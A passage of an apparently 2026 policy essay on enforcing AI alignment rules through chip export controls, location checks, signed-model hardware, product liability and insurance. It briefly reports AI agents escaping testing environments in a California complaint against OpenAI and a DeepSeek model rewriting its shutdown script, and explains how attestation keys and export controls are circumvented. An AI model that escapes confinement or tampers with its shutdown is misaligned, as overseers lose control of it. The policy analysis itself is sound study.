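In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court struck down the flag rule on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, without deciding whether the flag was a good idea. It held that Congress had given the FCC authority over receivers only while they receive a broadcast, not over what they do with a programme afterwards. The Commerce Department could face the same objection if it used its power over chip exports to control what Americans run on chips at home. A legislature that wants chips that run only approved models should authorise that requirement explicitly.

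### Why copiers recognise banknotes

Banknote detection has lasted for more than twenty years. Colour copiers and scanners had made counterfeiting easier, so a group of central banks commissioned technology that recognises a banknote in an image. According to Currency News, the central banks embed a digital watermark in the note's artwork, and a copier that detects it stops and alerts the user. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that Photoshop prevents customers from opening detailed pictures of banknotes. In 2004 the European Central Bank wanted the EU to make the technology compulsory, The Irish Times reported, but big manufacturers had already begun adopting it voluntarily.

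Few people minded, for several reasons. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for an accurate copy of a banknote, and central banks offered approved images to those who did. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) also said that the technology could not track anyone's use of a computer and would not affect performance. Software companies got the code free. The public heard little about the feature at first because, as Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported, the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it. A democratic legislature could hardly keep a requirement for aligned AI quiet in this way, and shouldn't try to.

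The method doesn't carry over to AI, mainly because it relies on a watermark. Central banks design banknotes, so they can add a mark for copiers to detect. Nobody marks unaligned models, and someone who has removed a model's safeguards has good reason not to mark it. Regulators could instead mark approved models and block all others, but many more people would then stand to lose lawful uses, as they would if copiers rejected every page without an official stamp.

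### Limiting who gets chips

Governments can use accelerators to enforce a rule by limiting who gets them, checking where they are, or making them reject unapproved models. Only the limits on sales are widely used. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to slow Chinese AI development, though its policy has changed direction several times. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's diffusion framework, then relaxed the rules for some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 percent tariff on them.

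Officials have since tightened the rules again. In June 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap that could have let chips reach embargoed countries through third countries, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. The November 2026 rules on overseas data centres deal with companies that rent the chips instead of buying them.

Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that chips with as much computing power as between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower figure is fairly well supported, but anything above it depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

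Trade records are consistent with this. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Prosecutors have also brought large cases. One involved a network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people over servers and technology worth $2.5 billion.

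Still, on that median estimate, two-thirds of China's computing power came from other sources, and Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity for K3 suggests that the controls do hurt. A leak of this size matters much more for running models than for training them. If the 660,000 were all H100s, they could hold 33,000 copies of K3, and a single copy might be enough to make a law on alignment fail.

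Export controls treat buyers differently depending on their country. A legislature could adapt them to alignment by allowing large chip sales, at home or abroad, only if the buyer runs only certified models and admits inspectors. The threshold for a large sale is hard to set. A threshold of 1,000 chips would cover every major cloud company but not someone with the 20 chips needed for K3. Lowering it to 20 would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

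### Checking where chips are

A seller who vets the first buyer of a chip may still not know where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make a chip's location verifiable. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists the methods in the draft as inspections of the buyer's premises, statements by the companies, and signals from the chip.

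The usual way to locate a chip by signal is to time its reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys an accelerator and secretly ships it to Beijing, about 4,300 kilometres away. The round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur would then take at least about 29 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is and cause some false alarms, but nothing can make the chip seem nearer as long as the secret key stays inside it.

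The industry disagrees in public about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster's account is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia had described optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Three companies that make location technology and would profit from the law, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have also told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

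*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that on 18 November negotiators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, found two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it describes the inspections only as "periodic". A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can bring the chips back for the day. Both criticisms seem right, and Congress could fix the second by adding "unannounced".

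With location checks, an inspector would know which building to visit, and an owner would find it harder to move chips abroad to avoid a rule on what they run. A regulator could not use the checks to determine whether a chip was running an aligned model.

### Letting chips run only approved models

The most ambitious proposal is a chip that enforces the rule itself. It would rely on digital signatures, which phone makers and console makers have long used to keep unapproved software off their devices. Applied to AI models, signing would work as follows:

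1. The regulator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to chip makers, who build it into every chip.
2. When a model passes the official tests, the regulator computes a hash, or fingerprint, of its weights and signs the hash with the private key.
3. An operator loads the model together with the signature.
4. The chip computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature. If they match, the model runs. If not, the chip stops.

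Remote attestation is a gentler alternative, in which the chip reports what it is running and somebody else decides what to do about it:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. An inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip computes hashes of the software and weights that it has loaded, and signs them together with the random number.
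4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the hashes in a register of approved models.

A valid signature proves that the file is the one the regulator approved, but not that the model is aligned, because the chip can't judge behaviour. If the official tests missed a fault, every chip would still run the faulty model, because its signature would be valid. Blaze found a version of this problem in the Clipper chip, which could confirm that a field had the right checksum but not that it contained a key the police could use. Like a certificate, the signed hash should cover the operator's standing instructions and tools as well as the weights.

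A signature rule is harder to apply to accelerators than to phones. A chip runs both a language model and a weather simulation as a long series of multiplications. A rule that covered only AI models would need a way to recognise them, and a programmer could try to disguise one as something else. If every program needed a signature, researchers couldn't run a new one until an official had signed it. Developers also have to run unapproved models to finish and test them, so the scheme would need exempt chips, whose owners could misuse the exemption. A hospital that fine-tuned an approved model every week would also need a new signature every week.

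*The Open-Weight Paradox* nevertheless argues that rules in hardware are better than restrictions on weights, because anyone could still download a model while the chips checked how people run it. Its proposals include FlexHEG, a design that would surround an accelerator with a secure processor and a tamper-resistant casing. It also proposes limiting the computing power available to anyone who won't attest what they are running, which avoids some of the difficulty of recognising models. Sastry and colleagues mention the related idea of restricting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A cap of a few hundred would hinder large training runs without anyone needing to know what the chips were computing, but it wouldn't affect K3, which needs only 20.

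### How secure the hardware is

Some of this technology is already on sale. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or change. These processors can produce attestation reports. Cloud customers use the environments to protect their data from the company that owns the server.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat such protections. In October 2025 an academic team showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys that some current Intel processors use for attestation. A machine with such a key could send false reports that looked genuine. Processor makers generally say that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, which is reasonable when the machines belong to a cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect. But under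 an approved-model law, the person trying to cheat may be the machine's owner, who has years of private access to it.

How much this matters depends on how many chips one break compromises. If an attacker has to open each chip separately, cheating remains slow and expensive, and the manufacturer can cancel the certificate of any chip it finds was tampered with. If a design flaw lets the same attack work on every chip, as happened with DVD players, the scheme could fail everywhere in a week. Inspections should therefore accompany attestation. Inspectors can visit a few data centres at random and compare the power they use with the work they report, a check that doesn't rely on the chips' attestations.

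### Old chips, better software and foreign factories

Millions of old chips will go on working without whatever Congress requires of new ones. The broadcast flag would have had the same gap, because it exempted every receiver made before the deadline. For the largest data centres, the gap closes fairly soon. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that growth continues, the chips in use today will supply about 38 percent of all capacity in a year and 6 percent in three years. That would be enough for a law aimed at frontier training. It would not be enough to stop someone from running one altered copy of a model, since the 20 old chips that can run K3 today will be able to run it until they wear out.

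Efficiency gains create a similar problem. Chatham House thinks that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's best-known model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Any fixed hardware threshold will therefore cover less and less of what a regulator cares about. Chatham House's argument is weaker for the most advanced models, because a company with many chips can use the same efficiency gains to stay ahead. In the meantime, a hardware rule gives defenders some months between when an ability first appears and when it reaches home computers, which they could use to repair software flaws.

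Chinese factories are a smaller threat to hardware rules than one might expect, at least for now. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 or 2 percent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. These figures suggest that China could not soon replace American chips for training. But even 1 percent of American production is enough to run thousands of copies of K3, and none of Huawei's chips would contain an American regulator's key. If American chips blocked unapproved models, some foreign buyers would buy Huawei's slower ones, which didn't. An agreement between the American and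 Chinese governments would address this much better than any engineering could.

### Who would hold the keys

Whoever controls the signing key would decide which models anyone could run on a large machine. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the main risks of governing computing power. After the June order against Fable, the worry is plausible. Officials with the key could also switch off an open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers, even if they merely disliked its answers. Anyone who stole the key could approve any model.

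Clipper's designers partly addressed this problem by splitting each key between two agencies. A signing scheme could go further by requiring, say, signatures from three of five bodies, at least one of them a court or an independent agency. The law could also require a hearing before officials withdraw an approval, except in an emergency, so that a hospital would not lose its software because of a political quarrel.

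Privacy is easier to protect. An attestation report could confirm that a model is on the approved list without revealing which model it is or what its users ask, just as a copier can detect a banknote without recording who tried to copy it. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. That would exempt home computers and most university machines, and with them nearly all the small altered models now in circulation. To cover those models too, a legislature would have to require the regulator's key in ordinary laptops and gaming cards, and voters would probably object, as the public did to the broadcast flag.

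## Using liability

A small altered model on somebody's laptop needs no hub, cloud or special chip, so rules about those have little effect on it. Liability applies to people instead, so anyone who causes harm with a model may have to pay for it, wherever the file came from. A ban requires officials to decide in advance what firms may not deploy, whereas liability lets firms choose their own precautions and has a court set damages if harm occurs. A hospital that fears large claims might retest its model every week, while a florist might reasonably never retest.

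Under negligence, a person pays for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Under secondary liability, one person pays for someone else's wrong, usually because the first person encouraged it, or profited from it and could have stopped it.

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

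B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a firm has fine-tuned a model to answer patients' questions. Retesting the safeguards would cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a $5 million injury from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. On average the test prevents $40,000 of harm, so skipping it is negligent. A firm that expects to pay for the whole injury will run the test without an inspector telling it to.

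But a firm with only $1 million can't lose more than that, so the test is worth just $8,000 to it. And if only a quarter of injured patients could prove what had hurt them, even a rich firm would save only $10,000 by testing. In both cases, skipping the test is cheaper.

### Suing the makers of file-sharing programs

After the courts closed Napster, two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away file-sharing programs that had no central index. The companies could not see which files their users copied, and two lower courts held that this protected them. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The Court found three signs of that purpose. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's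 former users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased.

Grokster shut down that November and agreed to pay $50 million. Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, notes that the record and film companies won every major case against the makers of file-sharing programs, and that the best-known makers effectively left the market. File sharing continued. Davis Wright Tremaine (2006), an American law firm, reported that the average number of users had more than doubled between September 2003 and June 2005, to nearly 9 million. By 2007 the average was close to 10 million. The lawsuits may have slowed the growth, but they did not reverse it. The number of file-sharing projects on SourceForge, a site for open-source software, also grew, from 2,180 in October 2007 to 3,502 fourteen months later.

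Giblin's explanation is that copyright law had developed around machines such as the video recorder. Making one took a large investment, so there were few manufacturers, they wanted a profit, and they had money to lose in court. None of this has to be true of a program. Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, wrote a working file-sharing program in fifteen lines, and his readers spent a week competing to write a shorter one. Many later developers gave away both their programs and the source code. Hobbyists remained after the lawsuits had driven the companies out.

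The AI industry is similarly divided. The developer of a leading model resembles the maker of video recorders, while the people who strip safeguards are more like Giblin's hobbyists. Liability is therefore likely to affect the behaviour of developers and commercial sellers much more than the supply of free altered copies.

After failing to stop the programs, the record companies turned to internet providers. In 2018 they sued Cox Communications, which had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that those subscribers were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the verdict in March 2026. A provider that knows about its users' infringement is now liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet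 Service Providers* (2026). Two justices agreed that Cox should win but complained that the majority had left providers with little reason to act on notices. The ruling will probably also affect a suit for up to $2.6 billion against Verizon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026).

*Cox* is a copyright case and does not bind judges applying other laws to AI. If they borrowed its rule, a general model hub would probably escape liability even if it knew that some of its users were fraudsters, but a site that advertised models for writing phishing emails would not. The majority also observed that Congress normally creates secondary liability explicitly. A drafter who wants hubs to answer for models that they know have failed a test should write that duty into the statute, as California did for image generators that do not mark their output.

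### Truck owners who remove the pollution controls

The closest precedent for removing a model's safeguards comes from diesel trucks. The manufacturer sells a truck that complies with emissions rules and the owner then disables its emissions controls, whereas Volkswagen cheated on the cars it sold. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) describes the usual methods as an electronic "tuner" that reprograms the engine's software and a "delete" kit that removes the soot filter. Owners do it for power or better mileage, and sometimes to avoid expensive repairs.

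The US Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for stopping this. Based on its investigations, EPA (2020) estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15 percent of those originally sold with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. EPA cautioned that it was counting only the tampering its investigators had found. On an agency podcast, a staff member estimated that the true rate could be as high as 40 percent of all diesel trucks (EPA 2023).

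A leakage rate of at least 15 percent is high for a rule with such heavy penalties. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* lists penalties of $45,268 for each altered engine and $4,527 for each device sold, so a dealer who sold 10,000 tuners could owe $45 million. The Drive (2026) reports that some sellers have paid seven-figure sums and others have gone to prison. Yet according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, many advertised openly online and were never penalised, partly because the agency had too few people to pursue them. If a dealer makes $500 on each tuner, selling them is profitable on average unless the chance of paying the full penalty exceeds 11 percent.

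Federal enforcement then weakened. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. Two months later the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with the diagnostic software. CBS News describes an internal memo by Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, and a legal theory that these were only civil offences. Civil penalties remained available, but E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* calls the decision a reversal on a priority of both the first Trump and Biden administrations. Marquette (2026) reported in *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* that Trump also ordered a rollback of the penalties in June 2026, saying that the government was "arresting people for fixing their car". Nine more pardons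 followed in December, according to Fix (2026) in *Trump pardoned the diesel-delete dealers*.

The agency has also proposed dropping a safeguard built into trucks, as *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) reported in July. Modern diesels inject a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and if the tank runs dry or the system fails, software cuts the engine's power until the driver fixes the problem. Truckers had good reason to complain, because a faulty sensor could cut the power of a truck that was working properly. But environmental groups calculate in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles up to 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. The groups oppose the plan, so they had an interest in a high figure. It is still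 plausible that so few vehicles could have such a large effect, because the groups say emissions can be up to 100 times higher without the fluid.

AI safeguards could lose public support in the same way if they often refuse lawful work.

Enforcement depended almost entirely on officials, because someone with asthma can't show which truck's exhaust made it worse. Private lawsuits might otherwise have kept up the pressure on sellers after the government lost interest. Victims of AI will sometimes find it easier to show what harmed them. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice may have the conversation saved on a phone, and can sue even if the president opposes the rule. But someone who lost money to a scam email will rarely know whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

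### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to bring liability claims over AI. Its Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install a copy or use it over a network. Kimi K3 came out in July, so its original release falls under the old rules, but a product built on K3 and first sold in 2027 will fall under the new ones.

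The claimant still has to prove a defect, some damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the maker's carefulness is no defence. Since few customers can examine an AI model, the directive eases the burden of proof in several ways:

1. A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
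2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The second is the most useful for a law on alignment. If the law required every deployed model to pass an official test, a customer injured by a model that had not passed could point to that fact instead of hiring experts to explain the model's behaviour to a judge.

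A manufacturer normally has a defence against liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed how its model would behave in some new situation, and it would often be right. The directive lets member states remove this defence in limited circumstances. A legislature that wants developers to bear the risk of such behaviour would have to remove it, and should expect them to charge more or release fewer products.

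Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A business whose AI agent emptied its bank account would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* considers product liability for those who deploy modified models the main legal response to the removal of safeguards.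 It concedes that liability gives commercial firms an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model for free will usually not be liable.

### American lawsuits and bills

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so claimants use general state law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of ignoring experts' warnings and releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence.

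The strict liability count depends on whether a chatbot is a product, and American courts have often treated software as a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out, and has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California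 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Suits like this let the state act on a danger to the public without waiting for each victim to prove a loss, which overcomes one weakness of liability. But they can also discourage companies from studying their models' faults and publishing the results, because the results can be used against them in court. California argues that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. American courts already address a similar problem by not treating repairs made after an accident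 as proof of earlier carelessness. A law on alignment could require every large developer to keep and share records of the faults it finds, so that no company gained by staying ignorant. It could also reduce the penalty for a company that reported a fault promptly and corrected it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also been investigating. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic expected significant costs and possibly changes to its model design. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a false claim that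 a model is safe. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that power, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules. A deployer who substantially modified a system would be liable as its developer, and foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from suits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish certain details about how the systems work. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

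### One injured customer and four possible defendants

Suppose that in 2027 a small software firm in Lyon downloads an open-weight model from a hub, fine-tunes it on thousands of emails from pharmacists, and sells the result as a shopping assistant. A pharmacy chain puts the assistant on its website under its own name, using servers rented from a cloud company. The emails are harmless, but the fine-tuning has weakened the model's tendency to warn people about dangerous combinations of medicines. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks about a painkiller, gets no warning, and is hospitalised with internal bleeding. Her losses come to €300,000.

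She can prove the damage with hospital records. To prove the defect, her lawyers ask for the fine-tuned weights, and an expert asks the original and fine-tuned models her question a hundred times each, since a model may answer differently each time. Suppose the original fails to give the warning 2 times and the fine-tuned one 39 times. A pharmacy assistant that omits a vital warning that often is surely less safe than customers are entitled to expect. Finally, she has to show that she took the painkiller because of the answer and that the combination caused the bleeding. If the firm can't disclose the weights because it has deleted them, the court may presume the defect. Deployers should therefore keep every version they have used with the public.

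The same test helps to divide the damages. Of the 39 failures, about 37, or 95 percent, are due to the fine-tuning. If the original model had failed 25 times, the fine-tuning would account for only 14 of the 39, or 36 percent, and the original developer would bear more responsibility.

| Party | Under the EU directive | In an American negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Exempt if it released free and open-source software non-commercially; otherwise liable only if the model was already defective | Liable if it carelessly released a faulty model or failed to warn about a fault it knew of |
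| Software firm that modified the model | Liable as manufacturer of the assistant | Liable if a reasonable firm would have retested the safeguards |
| Hub and cloud company | Probably not liable, since neither presented the assistant as its own | Probably not liable without knowledge of the fault and a duty to act on it |
| Pharmacy chain that deployed it | Liable as a manufacturer, because it put its own name on the assistant | Liable if it failed to check the advice its website gave |

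The software firm should be liable even if it fine-tuned the model only a little, because it sold its own product with the model as a component, and a manufacturer is liable for its components. The firm might argue that a little fine-tuning is not a substantial modification, and the European Commission's threshold under the AI Act, a third of the computing power used to train the original, seems to support this. But liability for a component doesn't depend on how much the manufacturer changed it.

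The pharmacy chain can't blame the software either. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

The developer's liability is the hardest to settle. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its hosted service may be acting commercially even though the download is free, and a licence with conditions like K3's may not count as open source. If the exemption doesn't apply, the developer will argue that someone else introduced the fault after release. The customer's best answer is that ordinary, well-meaning fine-tuning often weakens safeguards, so a model that loses them this easily was defective from the start. But developers still have no reliable way to make safeguards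 last, so a court that accepted this argument could expose them to liability for nearly every open-weight release.

A sensible compromise would make the firm that modified the model responsible by default. The developer would share responsibility if it knew that common kinds of fine-tuning removed a safeguard but didn't disclose this. This would give the developer a reason to test how fragile its safeguards are and publish the results, and the modifier a reason to read them.

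If the software firm has only €50,000, the customer need not lose the other €250,000. Under the directive she can claim the full amount from any liable party. If the pharmacy chain pays her, it would then have to recover what it could from the firm. The chain therefore has good reason to ask who altered the model, and whether they can pay, before it buys an assistant. The same rule helps victims in many cases where the person who altered the model is anonymous or abroad. If the Lyon firm had started from an altered copy posted by an unknown account, the firm would still be liable. But if a fraudster in another country ran that copy himself, his victims would probably have nobody to sue.

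### When the defendant cannot pay

A legislature could require anyone who deploys a modified model for risky purposes to carry insurance, as most countries do with drivers. The firm with only $1 million had little reason to run a $20,000 test, but that would change if it had to insure against the full $5 million injury. A 1 percent risk costs an insurer $50,000 on average and a 0.2 percent risk costs $10,000, so an insurer that could verify the test would charge about $40,000 less to a firm that ran it. After paying for the test, the firm would save about $20,000, even though it couldn't afford to pay for the injury itself.

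Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk and are willing to cover it. Some are doubtful because they have little claims history and one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen separately. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general business cover. Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI failures. Compulsory insurance might help that market grow faster, but if few insurers joined it, they would in effect decide who could deploy AI. A legislature could start with a few uses, such as medical advice, where claims are easier to value.

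Much larger losses need a different arrangement. American nuclear operators must each buy $500 million of private insurance and then share any losses above it, up to about $16 billion across the industry. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety. The leading AI developers could form a similar pool. It would help with an attack that shut down a power grid for a week, but no pool could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Also, a company that expects to go bankrupt at $20 billion gains nothing financially from preventing a loss of $2 trillion.

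Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The court would add $10 million in punitive damages, which is $100 billion multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance. Companies would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate a tiny probability from almost no data, and a tenfold error would change the punitive damages tenfold. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, so Congress might need to authorise a fixed penalty instead.

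Fines for breaking a safety rule avoid most of these difficulties, because they don't require an injury or proof of what caused it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework or to follow its own. A fine for deploying a modified model without retesting it could work the same way. As with the diesel tuners, its effect depends on the chance of being caught. If inspectors find one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $200,000 to deter a firm from skipping a $20,000 test. The firm with $1 million could pay that fine, though it couldn't pay for the $5 million injury.

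## Choosing a combination and checking that it works

No single means of enforcement covers every unaligned model, so a legislature will have to combine several. Which ones it needs depends on whether the harm grows with the amount of unaligned use or can come from a single copy. Flattery does harm roughly in proportion to the number of users, whereas one user might make a pathogen with a model's help and start a pandemic.

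The same leakage can therefore be tolerable in one case and disastrous in the other. A rule that stops 94 percent of unaligned use would prevent about 94 percent of the harm from flattery. For the pathogen, suppose that 1,000 people would try to make one with an unaligned model, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding. Without the rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If only 6 percent of them could evade the rule, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. But people planning mass murder will try much harder to evade it than people who want flattery. If 95 percent of them get hold of a model, the chance is 61 percent, even if leakage across all users is still 6 percent.

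### Leakage by type of user

This table gives illustrative figures for a case in which a law on alignment is already in force. All use of AI adds up to 100 units.

| Who runs the model | Units of use | Share that breaks the rule | Units that escape | Means that can change the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted services | 85 | 1% | 0.85 | Tests and stop orders on the developer's servers |
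| Businesses running their own models | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | Liability, purchasing rules, duties on cloud companies |
| Hobbyists | 4 | 60% | 2.4 | Duties on hubs, licensing of what developers publish |
| Malicious users | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | Licensing before publication; hardware rules, for the largest models only |
| Total | 100 | | 5.7 | |

Total leakage is 5.7 units, yet almost all the malicious use escapes.

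The shares differ partly because hosting companies run filters that other operators can leave off. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters in late November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with them and 40 percent of the time without them.

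Each means of enforcement mainly reduces leakage from one group of users. Britain's largest round of website blocks cut piracy by about a fifth. If removing failed models from every hub cut the hobbyists' 60 percent by the same proportion, leakage would fall by half a unit. Compulsory insurance that cut the businesses' share from 15 to 5 percent would reduce leakage by one unit. Neither measure would reduce leakage from malicious users.

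The total also counts every unit as equally harmful, which is reasonable for flattery but not for fraud. If a unit of malicious use does 20 times as much harm as any other unit, about 20 percent of the possible harm escapes, rather than 5.7 percent.

The estimate depends most on where people go when a rule annoys them. Suppose the regulator tightens its tests until no hosted model breaks the rule, which cuts leakage by 0.85 units. But the stricter models refuse more harmless requests, so users responsible for 5 of the 85 hosted units start running models at home and behave like the other hobbyists. Total leakage then rises to 7.85 units. With these figures, the stricter test does more harm than good if it moves more than about 1.4 units from hosted models to home ones.

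A legislature concerned with flattery or routine deception could therefore combine moderate tests for hosted models, liability for businesses that alter models, and duties on the main hubs. It could exempt hobbyists who share nothing. If it fears a pathogen, it has to act before anyone publishes the weights, so it needs to require a licence for the first release of the most capable models. It also needs protections that work whichever model a criminal uses, such as requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders.

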